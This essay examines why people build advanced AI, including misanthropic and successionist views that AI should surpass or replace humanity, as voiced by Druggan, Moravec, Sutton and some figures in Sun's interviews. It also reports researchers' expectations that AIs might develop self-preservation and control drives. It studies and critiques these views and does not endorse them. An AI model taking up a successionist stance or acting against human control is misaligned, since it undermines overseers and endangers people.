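# Misanthropic and reformist motives among people drawn to building advanced AI

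## What the motives are and how they can be known

Most of the reasons people give for building advanced artificial intelligence are ordinary, such as an interesting problem, good pay, or the wish to end some disease. But some builders and champions of AI have said they hope it will surpass, correct, govern, or replace human beings. Such hopes go back at least to the university laboratories of the 1960s. They matter for safety because someone who would not mind humanity losing control of its machines has less reason to guard against it.

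Two remarks from 2025 illustrate the range of motives. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) that ten or more years from now AI might be "curing maybe all diseases". That July, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, dismissed an engineer, Michael Druggan, over his online posts. According to Tech Issues Today (2025), another user had written that they would prefer their child to live, and Druggan had replied, "Selfish tbh". In a longer post, he argued that if a future AI could have 10¹⁰⁰ times the moral significance of a human, it would be extremely selfish of him to stand in its way, even if it threatened him or the people closest to him.

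Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hassabis uses a stricter definition in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, where he requires every cognitive ability the human mind has. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

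### Misanthropy, reform and transcendence

Talk like Druggan's can express at least three different motives, all of which critics tend to call misanthropic. A misanthropic motive is a wish to build AI because one morally condemns humanity as a whole. A reformist motive is a wish to use AI to correct human failings, either by improving people and institutions or by governing them. A transcendence motive is a wish to pass beyond human limits such as death, the body or biological intelligence.

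It helps to ask what the person is complaining about. Someone who wants to copy their mind into a computer to avoid dying is complaining about death. They may think very well of people and want them to live longer. Transhumanism is the general view that people should use technology to change human nature in such ways. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes, with some suspicion, the dream that technology will extend the life of the imperfect body and free the mind from the matter it runs on. It associates this dream with the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Thelot's version, though, begins with a broken world that technology will fix, which is a reformer's hope, and people often hold that hope alongside transhumanist ones.

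People can want minds greater than ours without wanting to get rid of us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence now. Yet in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity should build it someday, and they endorse the idea of new minds that surpass the human one. They regard killing everybody who gets in the way of such a vision as the behaviour of a supervillain.

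The critic Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2022) groups "antihumanists," who condemn humanity, with transhumanists, because both look forward to a world without us and think it right that we should disappear. The philosopher Ian James Kidd's review, *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, shows how sharply the two groups disagree about technology. Antihumanists see science and ambition as the hubris that dooms us, while transhumanists think they will save us. So someone who condemns humanity for its technological hubris would be a poor fit for a technology company. Any misanthropes among the builders of AI probably condemn human conduct and expect machines to behave better. Transhumanism is compatible with that view, since its engineered successors are supposed to be morally superior to us as well as stronger and cleverer.

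### Misanthropy as a verdict

Dictionaries define misanthropy as hatred of mankind, but a few philosophers have recently argued that this is a mistake. In a 2018 book about how people treat animals, David E. Cooper described misanthropy as a critical verdict on humankind as it has come to be, because many kinds of failings are found throughout human life. Kidd (2021) builds on this account in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*.

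A list of human vices is not enough to justify the misanthrope's verdict. An opponent can accept the whole list and still blame a few moral monsters, or terrible conditions such as civil war. Kidd calls these replies confinement strategies. To block them, the misanthrope has to show what Cooper calls ubiquity and entrenchment, meaning that the failings appear almost everywhere and are too deeply rooted in our ways of life for a little moral effort to change them. One confinement strategy seems to have real force. According to Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, the industrial abuse of animals and the ruin of nature are most pronounced in the rich, carbon-intensive societies of the Global North. If that is right, a charge against all humankind blames a great many people who did little of the damage, and any remedy imposed on the whole species would fall on them too.

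A misanthrope can still feel affection for individual people. Kidd's example is Jonathan Swift, who detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas. Misanthropy does not require a theory of human nature, because the misanthrope is judging what people have become, whatever they may be like deep down. It does not require rage either. The Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, for example, was saddened by the moral state of the world.

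Kidd describes four ways a misanthrope may respond to humanity's failings. The names of the first two come from Kant. The Enemy of Mankind wants to harm people, or at least looks forward to their ruin. The Fugitive from Mankind flees to a monastery or an island. Kidd adds the Activist, who undertakes large projects meant to put humanity right, and the Quietist, who does not expect humanity to be put right and lives inconspicuously among its failings, doing good on a small scale.

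Kidd's example of the activist is Confucius, who thought the culture around him degenerate because people had abandoned ritual, wasted their talents and deceived one another. He taught anyone who wanted to learn, looked for rulers who would take advice and worked to restore the old rites and music. Late in life, after decades of rejection, he scaled down his ambitions.

The activist matters most for the study of AI, because the activist both condemns humanity and wants to reform it. A plan to have a superintelligence reorganize human affairs would be an activist project on the largest possible scale, and its author might think humanity appalling and still badly want it to survive. Kidd also describes "prospective" misanthropes, who think humanity falls short of what it will become in some enlightened future, and who may believe that getting there will take radical politics or divine intervention.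 Kidd was not writing about AI, but a prospective misanthrope could see a superintelligence as another way to get there.

Quietists have long objected to plans of this kind. *Why Misanthropy?* (Kidd and Morgan, 2023) presents their argument that nobody has an overall view of how a society works, so rapid and radical changes are liable to backfire, and that grand moral projects encourage hubris and recklessness in the people who run them. The worry is greater for advanced AI, which could do damage beyond the one state that a ruler following Confucius's advice could have harmed.

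By this account, Druggan was not being a misanthrope. His argument compares moral weights, and it would work just as well if humans were morally perfect. He was close to AI successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over the future even if humans die out. People can reach that view through contempt for humanity, but apparently they can also reach it by comparing moral weights.

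Hassabis's motives are a little more complicated than his hopes for medicine suggest. He told Perrigo that he did not expect people to get collective action together fast enough to do anything meaningful about the climate, that he would be very worried about society if he did not know AI was coming, and that "we need the cavalry today". These remarks show a low opinion of people's ability to cooperate, but they fall well short of condemning people. The remedy he has in mind is new sources of energy, which would work around the failure to cooperate without changing people much.

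### The ordinary reasons

People might try to make AGI for many reasons. Some want the salary, the prestige, the fun of a hard problem, or the pleasure of belonging to the group that works on it. Some want to use it to do science, end scarcity, live forever or bring back the dead. Some fear that a rival country or company will get there first. Others might want to understand their own minds, make something like a child, have power, or annoy the people who object. At the extreme, some want a greater mind than ours to exist, some want every human being to die, and some want all life to end because it contains too much suffering.

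(That last reason is not strictly misanthropic. Kidd and Morgan distinguish the misanthrope, who objects to human vice, from the pessimist, who objects to features of existence such as suffering and death. The world could be dreadful even if everyone in it were good.)

Such a list shows which motives are possible but not how common they are, since it gives wanting every human to die about as much space as wanting a salary. Surveys and off-the-record interviews with researchers are better sources for estimating how common each motive is. Even an accurate count could mislead about influence, because the people who advance the field most may not have the most common motives. For example, prestige might attract the most people while those driven by curiosity made most of the advances.

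People can also hold a belief that doesn't affect what they do. Someone may sincerely think that AI ought to replace humans, but work on it because the problem is absorbing and they need the money. Calling the belief a motive implies that they would have acted differently without it. That is a much stronger claim than saying they once expressed the belief, and usually nobody can check it.

### Reading motives from the evidence

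The limited evidence about these motives comes from people's writing, interviews and actions, and from what others report about them, all of which can be misleading.

Social media posts are the easiest evidence to find and perhaps the easiest to misread, because people state their views more starkly for an audience. Druggan's two-word quip, typed during an argument, is weak evidence of what he believes. In the same argument he said that in his ideal future humans and superintelligence would live together in peace, and after his dismissal he insisted that nobody in his movement was "anti-human" and that he did not want extinction. But Tech Issues Today reported that he still thought superintelligence was worth the risk even if it threatened humanity. That restatement is better evidence of his beliefs than the quip, because he had just lost his job over such opinions.

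A quotation may reflect only a temporary mood or stance. People can have misanthropic moods without holding misanthropy as a doctrine, and Kidd thinks that many who do hold it move painfully back and forth between the stances, from fury to a wish for escape to a burst of hope for reform.

Interviews allow for longer answers, but the motive a person gives depends on the question. When Perrigo asked for the best case, Hassabis said he had worked on AI all his life because it could be the most beneficial technology ever invented, then talked about disease and energy. Later in the same interview, when asked whether he saw himself as a scientist or a technologist, he said that "the whole reason" for everything he had done was the pursuit of knowledge. Both answers are probably true, but someone could quote just one of them to portray him as driven by the wish to cure disease or purely by curiosity.

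People's accounts of their motives also become neater in hindsight. Talking to James Manyika, a senior Google executive and so a friendly questioner, Hassabis traced his career to a childhood obsession with time, gravity and consciousness. He also recalled that he thought of himself as an engineer when he started out programming AI for games. These recollections are compatible, but a successful person looking back can choose from many early interests to explain a career.

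The investor Peter Thiel struggled to answer when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure (Fortune, 2025). Such hesitation is ambiguous evidence of motive. It might come from contempt, or from a transhumanist who hopes people will change a great deal and wonders whether the result would still count as the human race. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* names Thiel, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the Google co-founder Larry Page as part of a "misanthropic drift". It is a polemic against the very rich, and is better evidence of how opponents see these men than of what motivates them.

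A hostile source can quote someone accurately and still leave a false impression. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all, but they don't date the remark. *Can Humanity Survive AI* places it in a 2015 talk, so a reader who assumes it is his current view overlooks a decade in which he might have changed or refined it.

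Other witnesses describe people they do not name. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told a *Wall Street Journal* essayist that AI researchers regularly say at dinners and parties that humans should get out of the way. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* includes long extracts from the essay. Lanier thinks the idea is crazy, which may make him more likely to remember hearing it. He also said that few people actually believe it, though those who do hold influential positions. Many of the researchers who say it may not mean it.

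Norlock (2021) argues that calling someone a misanthrope attributes an identity to them and carries a value judgement, which is another reason to use the label carefully. Some writers go further and treat dark views of humanity as symptoms of a disorder. Kidd objects that this turns a reasoned judgement into a sign of dysfunction, though he grants that some gloom may be partly pathological. Nobody can establish that from a quotation, and Druggan's argument about moral weight would need an answer whatever his state of mind.

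Conduct seems to be better evidence of motive, especially when a person gives something up. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2026). That counts against simple greed, but it does not establish whether he was motivated by curing disease, curiosity or a preference for Google's terms. Those terms included a pledge that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military purposes. The pledge no longer holds, and Google sells DeepMind's AI to armed forces. Hassabis denies having compromised and says the world has become more dangerous. An outsider could conclude that he changed his mind, or that he went along with the change to keep access to the computers he needs. What a person does inside a large company also depends on what the company allows.

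Reasons that people adopt after they have chosen the work are the hardest to detect. Someone may take a job because the pay is good and the colleagues are clever. When friends ask why anyone would build such a thing, the newcomer settles on an answer, such as that it will cure cancer, that somebody worse would otherwise build it, or that intelligence is the destiny of the universe. By the time an interviewer hears the answer, it may be sincere. Companies also have reasons to encourage grand answers, and Hassabis himself suspects that people have watered down the definition of AGI partly to raise money. The best safeguard is a document written before the person had a career or a company to justify, but few people leave one.

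## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they want AI to replace humanity, or whether that wish motivates their work. Pollsters have mostly asked researchers what they expect AI to do and how worried they are. The answers are only loosely connected to motives. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everybody might be building it out of hope, out of resignation or for money, and would give the same estimate of the risk in each case.

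### What researchers hope and fear

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed the largest of these surveys to 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies, about 4% of the people invited. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that seems to count everyone who started the questionnaire. More than three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results are better evidence about the profession as a whole than about the few companies that build the most powerful systems.

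Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of these researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. The researchers had ordinary hopes for how AI could help people. They were enthusiastic about better education and work, and when asked where governments should spend more on AI, they favoured healthcare and education.

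The team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. About 11% of the answers concerned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Existential risk, such as AI taking over or wiping out humanity, accounted for 3%, and alignment and control for 4%. Another 1% expressed fear that progress might stall. Someone who wants machines to succeed humanity might give that answer, but so might someone worried about research funding.

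An older survey, from 2023, gives a gloomier impression. In it, 2,778 AI researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something about as bad. According to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, the median answer was 5% for most wordings of the question and 10% for one. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The two sets of figures don't really conflict, though, because a person can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

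A successionist who looked forward to human extinction could have answered both questionnaires truthfully without revealing that view. AI Impacts asked about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", which presupposes that extinction would be extremely bad, and the London team asked about worries.

Many AI scientists also think that AI is dangerous. Luye Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 of them by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI, and the largest group, about 41%, saw a lot of both. The benefits they see give them an ordinary reason to continue their work.

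*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable AI systems. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. Unlike a poll, the petition does not show what other employees at those companies think.

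These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers are eager to be replaced. But the results reflect opinions about policy, which a successionist could share. Someone who wants AI to inherit the future also has a reason to go slowly, because rushed development might produce a bad successor.

### Who wants AI built quickly

A wish for speed may be no better a clue to successionism than a lack of worry. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team did not define AGI, so respondents will have had different things in mind. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed).

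This combination is slightly odd if haste comes from not seeing the danger. The hasty and the worried may be different people, since nearly all the believers in inevitability named some other worry. Or some believers may reason that if AGI is coming whatever they do, holding back would delay the benefits and protect nobody. It is also possible that people who badly want AGI have talked themselves into thinking it certain. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they cannot tell whether the desire or the belief came first. Half the profession believes AGI is inevitable, so that belief is nearly useless as a sign that someone wants humans replaced.

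The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in 2025. Given a choice, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% chose AGI. Scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely to produce AGI, according to 76%. Opinion may have changed since then, but most respondents presumably did not think they were about to create humanity's successor. The survey did not ask why the 23% put AGI first, and they might have done so for the science, the medicine, the money or some less common reason.

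The most useful evidence about haste comes from a much smaller survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 answers. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They were asked about AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and chose one of four options: never build it, build it eventually but not soon, build it soon but not as fast as possible, or build it as fast as possible.

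Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the "controllable tool" cluster wanted AGI sooner and tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can just turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and preferred to wait.

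In this sample, the people who wanted AI developed quickly tended to expect it to keep following instructions. That view is nearly the opposite of successionism, because a tool without goals of its own would be a poor successor to humanity. The correlations come from few people, only about eighteen of whom worked in industry, so a handful of committed successionists at the big companies would not have shown up. Still, the results suggest that overconfidence about control is a much more common reason for haste than indifference to control.

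The respondents also showed little hostility to safety work. Only 17% agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time, and the industry group disagreed most on average.

Sympathy for machines also seems to be a weak sign of successionist views. In the same survey, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare we should care about. Successionists often believe this, and Druggan's argument about moral weight depends on something like it. But the belief barely correlated with the others, and safety researchers agreed with it most strongly, averaging 4.3 on a five-point scale against 3.2 in industry. People who worry about AI taking over seem at least as ready as their colleagues to think AI could matter morally.

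In a survey also published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers about systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that could feel something. The researchers were divided over whether anyone should create them. Answering yes does not reveal a motive either, because someone might want such systems as companions, as objects of study, or as replacements for humans.

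### Asking researchers for their reasons

Interviews could in principle reveal these motives better than questionnaires. In early 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments about existential risk and asking for their opinions. Gates didn't set out to learn why they did the work. Still, the interviews record how researchers respond when told that their field might end in catastrophe, and anyone who thought that AI ought to replace humans would have had a good opportunity to say so.

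Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used a language model to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the nine most common into the statements for the 2025 survey. They include the views that AGI is too far away to worry about and that we can always turn the machines off, but not the view that it would be fine for AI to replace us. This suggests that successionism is not one of the usual replies, though some researchers may still hold it. If one in twenty did, it would come up about twice in 42 interviews and could easily fall outside the top nine.

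One survey did ask researchers directly why they do their work, but it was small and the researchers worked on games. For *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) contacted 114 authors from two 2021 conferences and received 27 responses. Respondents explained in their own words why they had written a recent paper before seeing a list of possible motives to rate, so the list could not influence those explanations.

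About half of respondents mentioned personal interest in the topic unprompted. Of the 25 who answered the open question, five wanted their work to reach the games industry, four wanted to see it applied, three wanted to do something novel and three wanted to benefit AI. When respondents rated the motives out of five, personal interest had the highest average, at 4.7, and commercialisation the lowest, at 1.93. Respondents under thirty rated commercialisation at 1.5.

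Cook compares these answers with Lam's scheme from the sociology of science, which divides scientists' motives into gold (money), ribbons (prestige) and puzzles (the satisfaction of solving hard problems). The game researchers seem to have been motivated mainly by puzzles. However, Lam found that many scientists did not like to say that money motivated them, and Cook suspects the same bias here and asks readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal. Nothing in the reported answers looks like a wish to reform or replace humanity, but game researchers are perhaps not the group most likely to have one.

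Cook also read all the AI papers from one of the conferences and found that none mentioned the researchers' personal interest, even though the respondents rated it their strongest motive. The papers discussed cutting costs, helping businesses or giving AI new abilities.

Cook had done the same thing. As a doctoral student he built a system that invents games because he found the problem interesting. His first paper justified the system partly by claiming, without evidence, that it could ease the burden on game developers. He was new to the field and chose reasons it already accepted. It would be surprising if nobody working on AGI did this, since the acceptable reasons there are much grander. An engineer who says he is working to cure cancer or to create our successors may mostly like the problem.

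### What people at the AI companies told Jasmine Sun

Journalists have started asking staff at AI companies why they are building something that they think could destroy the world. Thompson (2026) raised this question in September 2026 in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who studies the culture of the AI industry, has asked individual researchers much the same question in off-the-record conversations of about an hour each. She described the results in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

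Sun's subjects thought that what they were building could do harm. When she asked what advice they had for an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI, almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knew in the industry expected AI to put a great many people out of work within a few years, and it was not unusual for a researcher to put the chance of AI killing everybody at about 10%. Sun said she probably wouldn't build AI if she believed such things, so she asked them why they were building it.

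Probably the most common answer was the hope of abundance. Those who gave it hoped AGI would end disease and make everything cheap, so that people could live on a universal basic income and spend their time with friends and family instead of doing demeaning jobs. This is partly a transcendence motive, since the hopes included immortality. But they wanted human beings to live longer and happier lives, and they thought that future was worth a painful transition.

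Sun also found a widespread belief that somebody was going to build AGI anyway, as half of the London respondents believed. An employee of Anthropic might be very worried about the consequences and yet think that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. By staying, the employee could at least help make a safer product. This belief explains why people don't stop better than it explains why they started, since people rarely take up a difficult career merely because someone else would otherwise have it.

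The third answer was the fear of being left without a stake. People in the industry joke that once AI does all the work, anyone who doesn't own a share of it will fall into a "permanent underclass" with no economic power, and so will their children. Sun thinks most of them do not believe this literally, but she had talked to many young workers who sought jobs at AI companies because of some version of it. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley told her that about half the students in her year had decided to graduate early and go to the AI labs, and had been choosing dissertation topics with those jobs in mind.

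Money seems to matter much more to people at these companies than it did to the game researchers, or perhaps people admit it more readily off the record. It also harms safety in a way unrelated to anyone's opinion of humanity. Sun has watched independent writers and policy advocates give up their roles to join the labs, leaving fewer outside critics.

Finally, Sun met a smaller number of people who did not much care whether humans stayed in control, or preferred that they didn't. At a conference workshop, one man complained that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, while he was more worried about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant humans. Another man, whom she calls very influential, told her on a walk that he was a lot more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen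 to humans next year.

Sun calls these views "successionist-lite". She thinks some people come to them because they believe a more intelligent species deserves more, and others because they find the AIs' future more interesting. The man with the monkeys clearly had a low opinion of people, though he may have been judging their intelligence rather than their morals. The man on the walk sounds more curious than contemptuous. Sun does not report that either man gave his view as his reason for working on AI.

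Her interviewer suggested a lot of this was posturing and edgy humour. Sun partly agreed, but said she pays attention to jokes because people use them to express things they can't say outright. Her impression that the believers are few but influential matches Jaron Lanier's, although they may well have been listening to some of the same people.

Sun's interviewees were friends, acquaintances and strangers, and she gives no figures for how many offered each answer. Her claim that the hope of abundance is more common than indifference to human control is an informed impression. Off-the-record conversations probably bring out franker answers than a questionnaire, but nobody else can check them.

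She also argues that a rare belief can matter a lot because so few people build frontier AI. Her example is DeepMind's early funding. The company had no product or business plan, and nobody wanted to back it until Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund decided it was worth a multimillion-dollar bet, simply because he believed AGI was possible and would be about the coolest invention ever. His view would have been an outlier in a poll of investors at the time.

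Sun thinks successionist-lite views harm the discussion of safety, because it is hard to agree on a policy with someone who does not accept that humans should stay in control of their governments. That seems right, but the worry is general, and she does not name a safety measure that anyone dropped for this reason.

### The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent

People who write about successionism sometimes say that 5 to 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction or replacement by AI. The figure appears to come from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, who was recalling his own conversations with AI professionals about extinction risk, not reporting survey results.

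A recollection like this shows that such people exist in the profession and that a well-connected person keeps meeting them, but it cannot support a percentage. People who will discuss extinction with a safety researcher are not typical of their field, and a shocking remark is much easier to remember than another person saying that extinction would be bad. If Critch had spoken to 200 people, 5% would be ten of them, and forgetting or misreading three would change the estimate by nearly a third. "Accept" is also a broad term. It could describe someone who argues that extinction would be all right if the AIs were much better than us, but who has not said that he wants it, let alone that he works on AI to bring it about.

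A survey could improve on this, but differences in who chooses to reply could skew its results. If 5% of researchers were successionists and they were twice as likely as their colleagues to fill in a questionnaire about it, they would make up nearly 10% of the replies. Such a difference is quite possible when only one person in twenty-five answers, as in the London survey, though successionists could just as well be less likely to reply.

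Some people would also be unwilling to admit to the view, even anonymously. Social scientists sometimes use a list experiment so that no individual has to. Half of the respondents see, for example, four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus the embarrassing one. If the second group's average count is 0.05 higher, about 5% of people agree with the embarrassing statement.

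List experiments, however, are very imprecise. If the 4,260 London respondents were split into two groups of 2,130, and the counts had a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error on the difference in mean counts would be 1.96 × √(1/2130 + 1/2130) ≈ 0.06, or six percentage points. Even a list experiment of that size could not reliably distinguish a 5% share from zero.

To measure motives, whether by survey or interview, a researcher would need to ask at least two questions: whether it would be bad if humans died out and AIs carried on, and whether the respondent would have chosen different work had they thought otherwise. People might answer the second question badly, since few of us know what we would have done, but without it the researcher would be measuring only opinions.

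### Whether the belief follows the job

In 2025 Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that people adopt successionism because it relieves the discomfort of doing dangerous work. If so, the belief would usually not be their motive for doing that work.

The argument begins with cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when two of their beliefs conflict. Someone who works on making AI more capable has probably heard the case that much more powerful minds would be hard to control, but also wants to be the hero of their own story, as almost everyone does. Kulveit adds other pressures: people find it sad to think of human skill becoming obsolete and dreadful to think of extinction, they like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from the past few centuries that technology generally makes life better.

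An idea that removes the tension has an advantage over its rivals whether or not it is true. Successionism can be assembled from existing ideas: that humans are cruel and foolish, that AIs may deserve moral concern, and that AI will replace us anyway. People who accept these ideas no longer have to feel like villains for building the thing that replaces us. On this account, people would often come to think badly of humanity because it made their work easier to live with.

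Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people who are socially close to AGI development, and to grow as AGI gets nearer. This part of the hypothesis is testable, but nobody seems to have tested it.

The surveys only partly fit the cognitive dissonance explanation. Bao's results suggest that many AI scientists see both high risks and high benefits, a position that ought to be uncomfortable. But many researchers are unfamiliar with the arguments that are supposed to trouble them. In Field's sample, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Staff at the frontier companies probably know more, but much of the profession may have little dissonance to relieve.

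People also have easier ways to relieve the discomfort of building a technology they consider risky. They can decide that the risk is exaggerated, as 43% of Field's respondents did, that it is better for careful people to build AGI than careless ones, or that AGI will arrive in any case. Sun heard the last two constantly. Kulveit lists such alternatives himself and says that successionism is one of the less common results. His theory therefore gives good reason to expect people to adopt some comforting belief, but it doesn't explain why a few choose successionism even though it will horrify their friends.

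Another objection is that a similar explanation could be given for people who fear AI. One could say they came to fear it because they enjoy knowing a terrible secret, but that would not make them wrong about the danger. Some successionists do not work in AI and have no guilty conscience to soothe. Others may have reached their view by thinking about consciousness and value, though Kulveit doubts that many did. He says these subjects are so hard that one can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that competent philosophers find plain mistakes in the successionists' reasons. But people can sincerely believe bad arguments and choose jobs because of them.

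The simplest evidence would be whether the belief or the job came first. If someone wrote at nineteen that machines should inherit the earth and joined an AI company at twenty-five, the job cannot have produced the belief. If the person adopted the belief two years into the job, Kulveit's account is more plausible, though the person may just have learned new arguments from colleagues. A researcher would need dated writing, or would have to question students before they look for jobs and again some years later.

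It would be better still to compare people who got a job with people who only just missed one. Both groups wanted to work on AI, so enthusiasm for replacing humanity should start out about equally common in each. If it then rose only among those hired, the work or the company would be the likely cause. One could also compare people within a company. If discomfort drives the belief, it should be more common among engineers who make the models more capable than among equally well-paid colleagues in accounting. But the same pattern would appear if the company recruited successionists as engineers, so one would again have to ask employees before they started.

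People who leave their jobs also provide evidence, because a view held to excuse a job should lose much of its appeal when the job ends. Druggan kept defending his view after xAI dismissed him, which is weak evidence against Kulveit's explanation in his case. The evidence would be stronger if he had also stopped working on AI and still held the view years later.

If a successionist accepted half the pay to work on machines meant to replace humans, or opposed a safety measure that equally ambitious colleagues supported, it would be hard to dismiss their successionism as an excuse. But a belief can also start as an excuse and later become a motive. An engineer might take the job for the money, adopt successionism to feel better about it, and then see no reason to object when the company cuts its safety tests.

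## The laboratories at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, 1960s to 1980s

Hans Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, spent much of the 1980s telling people that machines would replace humanity and that this should not trouble them. His interest predated his post there. He was already discussing the hope of duplicating human thought in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), when he was still at Stanford, although he was working among AI researchers by then.

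Some of the field's founders had similar hopes. Marvin Minsky attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave AI research its name, and later co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. His colleague Joseph Weizenbaum, who became a fierce critic of the field from within, recalled its history in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* (Pörksen), an interview from the end of his career. He said that from the beginning some researchers wanted to imitate the human mind and others wanted to build something better. He attributed to Minsky the view that God was not a very capable engineer, and that people have many superfluous weaknesses: they need sleep, learn laboriously, forget and die. This is an opponent's paraphrase from decades later, but Minsky's own later writing contains most of the same complaints.

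### Moravec's argument

Moravec's argument in *Mind Children* (1988), which the website organism.earth quotes at length, starts with evolution. For billions of years, living things passed on what they had in their genes. Then some animals evolved the ability to learn and to teach one another, and humans gained a second inheritance of knowledge and techniques, which they keep in brains, libraries and computers. This inheritance changes much faster than genes do. In *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, he wrote that technical society was rediscovering in years what biological evolution had taken millions of years to find.

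Culture still needs people to pass it on, but machines do more of this each year. Moravec thought they would eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next and, he wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

Moravec estimated when computers would match the human brain by comparing the retina with a computer. Each of the retina's million output cells reports about ten results a second, and a vision program needs at least 100 instructions to compute one such result, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years.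 At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The compromise factor is close to a guess, but a tenfold error would move the date by only about seven years. A decade later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he still put humanlike competence in a cheap computer forty years away.

Moravec did not think people could decide against this. *Computerized immortality* (Hirsh, 1987), an Associated Press feature, reports that he expected economic competition to make it unavoidable, since whoever makes worse decisions does less well, and that he thought a nuclear catastrophe could only delay it. In 1995 he said that "most of us would starve" if we tried to reverse the evolution of technology, according to a collection of predictions at Elon University.

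Someone could accept this forecast and be horrified by it. Moravec was not, because he saw the machines as our children. "They're carrying on all our abilities," he told Hirsh, only doing it better. *Moravec's Mind Age*, a review that circulated on a mailing list, explains the reasoning. Robots would be creations of our minds, as ordinary children are of our bodies, and since our minds are what make us distinctively human, robots would be our children in the more important sense.

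Most people accept that they will die and that their children will carry on, so if robots are children there is nothing new to be upset about. But parents who die don't normally take the rest of the species with them. Human children are also born with much the same feelings as their parents, whereas a machine could have every human ability and care about nothing that humans care about. Moravec's comparison establishes where the machines would come from, and perhaps that we would be responsible for them. It doesn't establish that they would be good heirs. (Richard Sutton would later use the same comparison.)

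Moravec complained that a few angry reviewers had used words like "horrific". *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a review in the *New Yorker*, describes him as asking us to redraw the tree of life from the roots. The title echoes his remark to Hirsh that we owe our existence to organic evolution but owe it little loyalty. A person could agree with that remark about evolution and still be devoted to the human race.

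### The robot surgeon

Moravec wanted to keep up with his artificial children. He wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if we had to spend it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries to us in baby-talk. He therefore proposed moving the human mind into a machine, and he described the operation in detail.

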